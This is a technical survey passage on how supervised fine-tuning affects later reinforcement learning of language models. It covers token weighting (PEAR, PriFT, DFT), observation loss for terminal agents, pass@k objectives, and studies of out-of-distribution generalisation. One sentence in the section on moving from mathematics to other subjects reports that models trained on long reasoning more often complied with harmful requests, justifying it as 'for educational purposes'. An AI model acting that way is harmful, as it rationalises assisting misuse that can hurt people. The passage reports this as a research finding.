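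Stopping SFT earlier is a simpler way to avoid overtraining. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* reports that stopping at the checkpoint with the most varied output gave the best results after reinforcement learning, better than stopping at the one with the highest score. The paper also proposes a loss that applies early stopping to single tokens and short stretches of text, so that the model can finish learning one part of a solution before another.

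### Weighting tokens by what comes after them

PEAR (February 2026) keeps every example but gives a token less weight if the model would rarely continue from it as the example does. Zhang and colleagues, who found that the ranking of SFT objectives changed during GRPO, reason that reinforcement learning will seldom follow such an example past that token, so imitating the token may be of little use.

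For each token y_j, let

Δ_j = π(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1}) / π_D(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1}),

where π is the model in training and π_D is the model that wrote the example. The weight of token t in a solution of T tokens is

G_t = γ^(T−t) · Δ_{t+1} · Δ_{t+2} · … · Δ_T,

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Training multiplies the ordinary loss on token t by G_t, which it treats as a constant.

Suppose an example ends with the tokens A, B and C. The probability of B after A is 0.9 under the source and 0.3 under the model being trained. The probability of C after B is 0.8 under the source and 0.4 under the model. Without the discount, A gets a weight of (0.3/0.9) × (0.4/0.8) = 0.17, B gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and C gets 1 because nothing follows it. A's weight does not depend on the model's probability for A itself.

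In practice, one or two tokens have much less influence than this. Products of many ratios are unstable, so Zhang and colleagues limit each Δ to between about 0.92 and 1.35, and A's weight in the example becomes 0.85. Large differences build up only over long stretches, such as a hundred implausible tokens in a row, which reduce the weight of the token before them to about 0.0003. Their discount factor of 0.999 also cuts the weight of a token 1,000 places from the end by 63 per cent, so the beginning of a long solution counts for less unless the rest is more probable under the model than under the source.

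For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B, then gave them all the same GRPO training. After GRPO, average pass@1 on five tests was 4 to 6 points higher with PEAR than with standard SFT for three of the models. The gain was 25 points for the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They attribute this larger gain to a greater mismatch between that model and Qwen3-8B. However, the model scored only 1 per cent on AIME 2024 after standard SFT and GRPO, so PEAR may have helped mostly by avoiding damage that standard SFT caused.

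Taking later tokens into account appears to be necessary. When each token was weighted only by its own Δ, three of four Qwen3 models finished 1 to 5 or 6 points below standard SFT. With PEAR, all four finished 3 to 5 points above it. A coarser version, with one weight for the whole solution, also beat standard SFT.

PEAR needs the source's probability for every token, which developers cannot get if people or a closed model wrote the solutions. They can use another model's probabilities instead. On logic puzzles that Qwen3-8B had solved, using Qwen3-32B's probabilities gave about the same pass@1 after GRPO as using Qwen3-8B's own. The two models belong to the same family, so it is unclear how well a substitute would work for human solutions.

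### Limiting the pull of improbable tokens

In standard SFT, the gradient on a training token's logit (its score before normalisation) has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The size is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 but only 0.10 for one with a probability of 0.9. A few unlikely tokens in an example can therefore change the model more than all the likely ones.

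*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits this with the clipping rule from PPO. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than a set factor compared with a recent copy of the model. With a limit of 1.28, a token with probability 0.01 stops contributing when it reaches 0.0128, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit because its probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore slows the learning of improbable tokens without affecting probable ones. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (ICML 2026) tests this strategy followed by reinforcement learning. Compared with standard SFT, clipping reduced forgetting on other tasks by 11.54 per cent and improved the final result on agent benchmarks by 7.09 per cent.

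Low probability alone doesn't show whether a token is worth learning. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, clipping mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which a model uses to switch from one approach to another. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) treats such words as useful for exploration and tries to protect them during reinforcement learning, while filtering out improbable tokens that are noise. The two methods don't necessarily conflict, because clipping during SFT slows the learning of these words but doesn't prevent it.

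*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced a more drastic method, DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability p for that token. The gradient on the token's logit then has size p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p, so for a token with probability 0.01 it is a hundredth of its size in standard SFT. DFT moved token probabilities towards 0 or 1, whereas standard SFT raised them more evenly.

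In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trace this to a feedback loop. A token the model already prefers gets a larger weight, so its probability rises, which increases its weight again. Tokens with a low initial probability get less and less training. When they tracked held-out examples during DFT, the median probability of the initially most favoured tokens rose almost to 1, and that of the least favoured fell towards 0.

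PriFT sets each token's weight using a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. One version, PriFT-prob, uses the frozen model's probability for the token as the weight. The other, PriFT-mass, gives a token a weight of 1 if that token and all those no more probable than it together account for at least half of the frozen model's probability, and 0 otherwise. The frozen model's most probable token always gets a weight of 1, even if its probability is only 0.2. Computing the weights takes one extra pass over the data, which adds about 17 per cent to the compute for two epochs of SFT.

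On five mathematics tests, replacing DFT's changing weights with frozen ones raised the pass@16 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.9 to 68.6 per cent. PEAR's weights also come from the model being trained, so a similar loop might affect them, but Wang and colleagues did not include PEAR in their comparison. They then trained some checkpoints with DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B-Base, in per cent.

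| SFT method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

Both versions of PriFT finished with a higher pass@1 than standard SFT. Standard SFT had the lowest pass@16 before reinforcement learning but finished level with the better PriFT version. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT finished ahead on both measures. None of the four methods preserved all the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter model, which had a pass@16 of 66.4 before any fine-tuning. The results also confirm that pass@k is a poor guide to the final result when comparing different SFT losses, since DFT had a higher pass@16 than standard SFT before reinforcement learning but finished almost 11 points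 behind it.

Favouring familiar tokens is risky when a task requires knowledge the model lacks, because the important tokens are then the improbable ones. Wang and colleagues designed PriFT-mass partly for this reason. They leave tasks that pre-training barely covers to future work.

### Predicting the environment's responses

SFT data for agents include the environment's responses as well as the agent's own text. In a computer terminal, for example, an agent writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command. Standard SFT trains the model to predict only the commands and the reasoning around them, with the outputs as context.

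ActObs (September 2026) includes them in the loss. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, define it as

−[Σ_actions log π(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}) + λ Σ_observations log π(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1})] / (N_a + λN_o),

where N_a and N_o are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives standard SFT, and ActObs normally uses 1. The method needs no extra data or computation, because the model already reads the observations.

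They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which observations made up about 45 per cent of the tokens. Both versions of each model then went through the same GRPO training, which rewarded only task success. The next table gives their percentage scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks.

| Model and measure | Standard SFT | ActObs | Standard SFT, then GRPO | ActObs, then GRPO |
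|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pass@1 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4B, pass@16 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B, pass@1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8B, pass@16 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

With the smaller model, ActObs roughly matched standard SFT before GRPO and scored higher at every number of attempts afterwards. With the larger one, it started slightly behind and finished lower on pass@1 but higher on pass@16. The pass@16 differences are small. With ActObs, the larger model solved 24 tasks instead of 21, and the smaller one 17 instead of 16. The standard errors for pass@16 after GRPO are 1.2 to 1.4 points and do not include variation between training runs. The clearest difference was on 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in training, where the smaller model's pass@1 after GRPO was 13.9 per cent with ActObs and 9.7 per cent without it.

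Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the SFT stage. At first, updates that improved the model's predictions of actions also improved its predictions of observations. Within 20 steps, the two update directions had become unrelated, so training on actions alone no longer improved observation predictions. By the end of standard SFT, the model predicted terminal output worse than it had before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that can predict what a command will do keeps more alternatives available. Consistent with this, after GRPO the models trained with ActObs were just as certain how to begin a command but less certain about its later parts, such as options and file paths.

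More randomness at test time did not have the same effect. Raising the sampling temperature of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on actions alone until its entropy matched that of the ActObs model changed none of its pass@k scores by more than 0.7 points. Training for an epoch on observations and then an epoch on actions gave a lower pass@16 after GRPO than training on both together. Increasing λ raised the larger model's pass@8 after GRPO but lowered its pass@1, so a developer choosing λ has to consider how many attempts the finished agent will get. The method has no obvious equivalent for mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response, because there are no observations to predict.

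### Rewarding success within k attempts

Reinforcement learning can reward pass@k directly by treating a group of k attempts as successful if any one of them is correct. For a problem with success rate p, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same factor that makes pass@k sensitive to rare successes. At k = 16, the factor is 7.4 when p is 0.05 and 0.0005 when p is 0.5. The objective therefore shifts training toward problems the model rarely solves and hardly sharpens the model further on those it often solves.

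*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this can lower pass@1 when updates that help with hard problems harm easy ones. Suppose an update raises the success rate per attempt from 0.05 to 0.06 on a hard problem and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.78 on an easy one. Average pass@1 falls by 0.5 percentage points, but average pass@16 rises by 3.4 percentage points because the easy problem is still almost certain to be solved within 16 attempts.

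Aiming at one value of k may not even be the best way to raise pass@k at that value. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising log p, whose gradient combines all values of k:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The right-hand side sums to ∇p/p, so ∇p is multiplied by 20 at p = 0.05 and by 2 at p = 0.5. Rare successes still count for more, but problems of medium difficulty keep contributing. In the paper's experiments, this method beat a pass@16 objective at every k, including 16. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1, the metric ordinary reinforcement learning maximises.

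Other work extends the idea to graded rewards, where the best of the k attempts determines the reward. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a gradient estimator whose advantages average zero, which should make training more stable. None of these objectives provides a signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

A pass@k objective shifts effort between problems, but it does not distinguish common from rare correct solutions to the same problem. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce correct solutions that are already likely. Their "unlikeliness reward" gives more credit to correct attempts to which the model assigned a lower probability than others in the group. They also found that more updates on each batch of attempts help, because the likely solutions soon stop gaining probability and the remaining updates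 act mostly on the unlikely ones.

The experiments used proofs in the formal language Lean, where a program checks every step. In ordinary mathematics problems, a program checks only the final answer, so extra credit for unlikely successes could reinforce lucky guesses.

### Varying the instructions during training

Another way to get different attempts is to add different instructions to the prompt. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) uses five general instructions, such as to look for a symmetry that simplifies the problem. In each group of eight attempts, five each get a different instruction and three get none. Training rewards the attempts as usual and also teaches the model to produce the correct attempts without the instruction, because users won't supply it.

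With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method achieved an average pass@1 of 25.6 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 24.4 for DAPO alone, a relative gain of 5 per cent based on five training runs of each kind. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 34.5 per cent against 36.1 for DAPO, but the runs varied too much to establish a loss. In a single trial run, the smaller model scored 12.9 per cent below DAPO when it was trained to imitate wrong attempts as well as correct ones.

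Dilkes and colleagues attribute the difference between the two model sizes to the instructions' effect on pass@256 before training. The instructions raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.544 but lowered the larger model's from 0.633 to 0.558. Measuring pass@k with and without the instructions is therefore a quick way to check whether the method is worth trying, although two models are weak evidence that this check works.

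This method helped the model find better solutions to learn from during training, but it did not stop reinforcement learning from narrowing what the model does by default. Without instructions at test time, the smaller model's pass@256 was 0.475 after this method and 0.483 after DAPO, both below the starting model's 0.512. Adding the instructions back raised this method's score to 0.508.

### The different assumptions behind PEAR and TailSFT

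PEAR gives more weight to examples that the model would plausibly follow, whereas TailSFT concentrates on those the model still predicts poorly. If a solution uses an unfamiliar method and the model has made little progress on it, TailSFT keeps training on it, while PEAR gives most of its tokens a low weight. Once the model has learned the solution, TailSFT starts to drop it and PEAR raises its weight.

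The two methods conflict less often than this example suggests. PEAR compares the model with the source, so it does not penalise a continuation that is improbable under both. TailSFT selects examples by how much the model has improved on them, so it can keep an example that the model reproduced well from the start. A developer could also combine the two, using TailSFT to choose the examples in a batch and PEAR to weight the tokens within them. Neither paper tests the other's method or a combination.

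TailSFT and PEAR differ on whether SFT should train on solutions that the model would not yet write. The case for TailSFT is that SFT can make these solutions likely enough to appear in repeated sampling, so that reinforcement learning can use them. The case for PEAR is that the model will rarely produce them even after SFT, so training on them is wasted or harmful. PEAR's reasoning seems most convincing when a small model imitates a very different one, which is where its gain was largest. TailSFT's seems more convincing when the model can learn the solutions and has enough data to do so. But PEAR also helped an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from another of the same size and family, so size and similarity alone do not determine which method to use.

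No shared benchmark compares all these methods. PEAR and PriFT both beat DFT on mathematics, but they used different SFT data and different reinforcement learning, so their margins over DFT are not comparable. The TailSFT experiments used another model family, and the ActObs experiments used terminal tasks. Most of the reported gains are a few points over standard SFT, and stopping standard SFT at a better point might achieve part of that. A fair test of any of these methods would therefore include an early checkpoint from standard SFT and run the same reinforcement learning from each starting model.

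## Performance on problems unlike the training data

The choice of starting checkpoint matters most when developers evaluate the model on problems that differ in kind or difficulty from its training data. On problems that resemble that data, a checkpoint that has had too much SFT can still do well by reproducing it.

Suppose a model learns a card game in which kings count as 10. Every prompt states this rule, so the model can either read the value from the prompt or write 10 regardless. An early checkpoint reads the value from the prompt on one attempt in five, and a later one on one attempt in 1,000. Their scores are the same as long as kings count as 10. If a new prompt sets the value at 13, the early checkpoint has a 97 per cent chance of using the right value at least once in 16 attempts, and the later one has a 1.6 per cent chance. Reinforcement learning on the original game does not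 directly encourage reading the value from the prompt, because always writing 10 earns the same reward. The model's behaviour under the new rule therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the starting checkpoint still tries.

Researchers have tested models on three kinds of change from the training data. The first keeps the task but changes its wording or rules, such as the value of a king in a card game. The second changes the subject, for example from mathematics to programming. The third keeps the instructions but makes the problems harder, with larger numbers or more steps. A model can handle one kind of change and fail at another, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

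### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) popularised the claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then continued from the same checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal compute. In the card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, answering with compass directions in training but with "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed the colour of the cards or used a different city.

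| Task | What changed | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Value of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | Value of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, images | Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
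| Navigation, images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered every score and PPO raised every score, but the sizes of these changes need careful interpretation. For changed direction words, the scores are the share of single steps the model got right. If the steps were independent, a rise from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent would raise the success rate on a ten-step route from 12 to 42 per cent. The test in other cities had only 18 routes, and the number completed fell by just one after more SFT, from three to two, while the PPO model completed 14.

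PPO's gain in the card game was small and depended on repeated attempts. The model could try each problem up to five times, with feedback after each failure. When Chu and colleagues varied this limit, the gain under the new rule was 0.48 points with one attempt and 5.99 points with ten. The new rule also made the game harder, because every test hand included a face card and the model had to calculate with numbers above 10, which had not appeared in training.

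SFT was still necessary, because PPO applied directly to the original Llama model failed in every run. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program could not extract an answer. PPO also failed when it started from a navigation checkpoint that had received so much SFT that it got fewer than 1 per cent of steps right under the new rule. That model kept using the training rule. Chu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning has limited effect when the starting checkpoint has had far too little or far too much SFT.

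### An early peak that the loss does not reveal

A comparison with only the final SFT checkpoint misses earlier changes in performance. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested many checkpoints during SFT. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) In the card game, performance under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 for LLaMA and 120 for Qwen, then declined slowly. SFT continued to checkpoint 1,100 for LLaMA and 800 for Qwen.

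The training loss and the loss on held-out games with the original rule both kept falling past the peak, and accuracy under the original rule kept rising, so the usual signs of overfitting were absent. Even the loss on solutions under the new rule was misleading, because it started to rise after about checkpoint 50, while accuracy under that rule improved until checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues explain that the model was getting worse at converting the face cards to their new values but better at finding a formula once it had the right numbers. The conversion errors raised the loss more than the better formulas lowered it.

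PPO recovered much of the performance lost under the new rule and only slightly reduced performance under the original one, but it never exceeded the SFT peak. It helped LLaMA only when started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it no longer helped Qwen after about checkpoint 800. LLaMA's best checkpoint under the new rule, number 140, was therefore too early for PPO to improve. When PPO started from very early checkpoints, the reward could rise while the success rate stayed low, because the card game penalises an illegal formula more heavily than a legal one with the wrong result.

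PPO worked when the starting checkpoint solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of problems under the original rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this range to the balance of rewards, since too few successes make the updates unstable and too much SFT leaves little exploration. The range is much narrower than the formulas for informative groups suggest, but those formulas describe GRPO, not PPO, and success rate was only one of many things that changed during SFT.

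The location of the peak is uncertain. In one set of measurements, the model solved 40 of 234 test problems at checkpoint 100, 41 at checkpoint 140 and 35 at checkpoint 150, and chance could easily produce these differences. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate, which makes the peak score harder for PPO to beat. When Qwen learned to find the rank of a matrix and was tested on determinants, the peak came late, at checkpoint 650 of 800.

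Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their robot models, which generalised better at first and later fitted the limited set of demonstrations more and more closely. But in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which tests harder combinations of learned skills, longer SFT, up to about 3,000 steps, improved generalisation after reinforcement learning, and further SFT made little difference.

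### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

The collapse under new rules may come from the training data rather than from SFT itself. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, point out that if an instruction never changes during training, a model can learn the task without using it. They tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring answers by the old one. A Llama model fine-tuned on answers alone was ignoring the new rule, since it scored 68 per cent on the card game in this test, almost as high as its 71 per cent with the original prompt.

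They then varied the instructions during SFT, giving face cards different values or replacing the names of moves in Sokoban with random words. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives the Llama model's success rates in the card game, in per cent.

| Training | Face cards worth 10, as in training | Face cards worth 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
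|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 96 | 93 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Short SFT, then GRPO | 92 | 83 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied rules raised the success rate from 0 to 72 per cent when face cards were worth 7, but only to 6 per cent when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, the values Chu and colleagues had used. The same model did just as badly with numbers from 14 to 19, so most of the remaining failure apparently came from the unfamiliar numbers. Their change of rules therefore largely made the problems harder.

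Training a Qwen model on Sokoban with varied names for the moves raised its success rate with new names from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent. On larger puzzles, with two boxes and a bigger grid, varied names alone lowered the rate from 19 to 9 per cent, but varied names and worked reasoning together raised it to 40 per cent.

SFT with both changes matched or beat GRPO in nearly every test; the main exception was five-card games with Llama. The comparison somewhat favours SFT. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying the results of reinforcement learning. They chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average score on these same tests. GRPO also did poorly with Llama in Sokoban, where it reached only 43 per cent even on the training puzzles. Lin and colleagues did not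 run GRPO from the models trained with varied instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would remain after GRPO.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Stopping SFT early can be a mistake when the model will face problems outside the training domain. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned pre-trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified reasoning, then tested them on programming, science and other subjects. After one epoch, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved greatly in mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. Over eight epochs, several of its scores in other subjects fell at first, then rose above their original level. The model's responses were longest when its performance was weakest and became shorter as its performance recovered.

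Repeating examples helped even when the number of training steps stayed the same. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 51.7 per cent on the programming test and 59.9 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.4 and 46.8 per cent for one pass over 20,000. Performance declined broadly only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate and the number of epochs and kept the learning rate constant instead of letting it decay.

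The recovery depended on the data and the model. Short, human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent, while short, verified solutions to the same problems raised it to 40.3. Long reasoning about the number puzzle Countdown raised it to 43.8, so the model had learned something from the searching and checking in the solutions, beyond their mathematical content. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less than the largest one, and one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse. Training on the long reasoning also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying it with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

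These results are compatible with the early peak in the card game. That experiment trained on short answers under a single fixed rule, which a model can learn quickly and then apply automatically. Long reasoning takes many passes to learn. The results also do not show which checkpoint is the best start for reinforcement learning, because Ren and colleagues measured average accuracy after SFT, and an extra epoch can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@k. They did compare SFT with GRPO from the same pre-trained model, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but they did not match the total compute.

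In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT generalizes worse than RL because it gets less data. GRPO trains on many attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses one solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. The original model scored 33.8 and the GRPO model 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem from the larger Qwen3-14B gave 34.9, and SFT on solutions from the GRPO model gave 38.7.

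They then matched the number of SFT examples to the number of attempts in the GRPO run. This required about 138,000 solutions, of which about 98,000 had wrong final answers but may have contained useful steps. SFT on the GRPO model's solutions now scored 43.7, and replacing a tenth of them with solutions from Qwen3-14B gave 44.4. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so this is a tie with GRPO. The result for Qwen3-8B-Base was also a tie, at 42.6 against 42.5. In the best datasets, 90 per cent of the solutions for Qwen2.5-7B and half of those for Qwen3-8B-Base came from a version of the same model that had already been trained with GRPO. SFT can therefore pass on the ability to generalise, but this approach still requires reinforcement learning.

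Part of the original gap was probably due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1 per cent, far below the 10 per cent or so expected from guessing. The scoring program probably failed to extract many of its answers. MMLU-Pro and a related test account for about 70 per cent of the gap between this model and the GRPO model.

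Hou and colleagues think more data helps because it includes rare solution methods. They removed these methods from the SFT data and counted how often the resulting model used them on MMLU-Pro. It used them 455 times and got 40 correct answers with them, compared with 550 uses and 108 correct answers for a model trained on all the methods. Including rare methods in the data therefore made the model use them somewhat more often, but most of the difference in correct answers must come from something else, such as using the methods better or presenting answers in the right format.

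Their theorem describes the same idea in a one-layer model. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the prompt. The training prompts contain a mixture of cues, so any of the K answers is right. Each test prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching answer is right. If the SFT data consist mostly of one common answer, both methods do well on the training prompts, but SFT does well on a test prompt only if its answer was common enough in the data:

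- If the answer made up at least 1/log K of the training answers for that question, the error is at most on the order of 1/K³.
- If it made up 1/K or less, the model succeeds at most half of the time.

Reinforcement learning has an error on the order of 1/K³ for every answer. However, the theorem assumes that the model starts with roughly equal probability on all K correct answers and that training uses the exact average reward instead of sampled attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore only has to preserve this variety, without discovering new answers. A starting checkpoint narrowed by SFT would not meet the equal-probability assumption. The condition for SFT is also demanding, because the shares add up to 1 and so at most log K answers can satisfy it, or four out of 100.

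### Reinforcement learning from different checkpoints

Few experiments vary the starting checkpoint and then test the result of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares narrow and diverse SFT data for training Qwen3-8B as an agent in a computer terminal. The two models scored about the same after SFT, but after reinforcement learning the one trained on diverse data was well ahead on average over four benchmarks, so a developer could not have identified the better starting point from the SFT scores. Reinforcement learning without SFT gave the worst result.

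Reinforcement learning can harm performance outside the training domain. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents got worse in other domains as reinforcement learning continued, but lost much less in domains that the earlier SFT data had covered. Broad SFT data can therefore protect abilities that reinforcement learning doesn't train.

The differences were largest in an experiment with a robot hand. In *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general robot model in five ways, saved four checkpoints from each for two simulated tasks, and applied the same reinforcement learning to every checkpoint. The reinforcement learning left the fine-tuned model unchanged and trained a small second model to choose the random noise from which the fine-tuned model generates movements. They tested the robot with objects in the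 two positions used for reinforcement learning and in two positions outside that range. Success after supervised fine-tuning did not predict success after reinforcement learning on one task and was negatively correlated with it on the other.

The best method trained only the part of the model that produces movements, not the vision and language part. At one of the later checkpoints for screwing in a light bulb, it reached 100 per cent success in the training positions and 88 per cent in the new ones, while no other method exceeded 33 per cent. Kuramshin and colleagues ran each kind of SFT only once. Some early checkpoints succeeded by turning the bulb with the palm instead of grasping it, which might not work on a real robot.

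*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) also found a usable middle range of SFT, for a 30-billion-parameter model learning to use tools. Reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started from SFT epoch 1 or epoch 16, so the developers started from epoch 8, although epoch 16 had a higher pass@1. Loss of exploration may not have caused the collapse. The mismatch between the probabilities computed during training and those computed while generating attempts was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8, and such a mismatch can also destabilise training.

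### Testing checkpoints for unfamiliar problems

A developer should compare checkpoints on held-out problems like those the finished model will face. Held-out loss on familiar solutions can predict the result on similar problems, but it did not predict the peak in the card game at all. If users will phrase requests in many ways, the test should include new instructions at the same difficulty. If they will bring harder problems, it should include larger or longer ones with the usual instructions. Separate scores are more useful than an average because the remedies differ: varied instructions for changes of wording, worked reasoning for harder problems, and broader data or longer training for new domains.

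The test should include pass@k as well as pass@1, although none of these experiments measured how well pass@k on unfamiliar problems predicts results on them after reinforcement learning. It is therefore safer to run short reinforcement learning trials from at least two checkpoints, one early and one late in SFT, and repeat the test afterwards. Without such a trial, the LLaMA checkpoint that did best under the new card rule would have looked like the obvious choice.

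Small test sets make these comparisons unreliable, as they do on familiar problems. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 questions improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.87 points when the choice was based on generated answers. Even then, it could not establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the final one. The study did not include reinforcement learning, which can enlarge or remove differences between checkpoints. The reported score should also come from problems that were not used to choose the checkpoint, because reusing them would make the checkpoint look better than it is.

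## Evidence that reinforcement learning mainly makes known solutions more frequent

The starting checkpoint would matter even more if reinforcement learning could not take a model beyond the problems it already solves. Yue and colleagues argued in April 2025 that current RLVR has this limit. In their experiments, trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given hundreds.

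### The comparison at many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B and 32B). They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained on grade-school and competition problems using GRPO without any SFT. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong competition results. For programming, they used two models that had undergone SFT before reinforcement learning. For visual reasoning, they used a 7B model trained on geometry.

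Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no solved examples. They set the temperature to 0.6 and sampled each token from the most probable ones that together held 95 per cent of the probability. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger mathematics tests and 1,024 on the small competition tests.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. On the AIME 2024 competition, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B led by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

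The scores on individual problems explain the crossover. Training increased the number of Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, but also the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

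Lower entropy accounts for only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also checked whether the choice of algorithm mattered by training Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which is easier. The table gives percentages.

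| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

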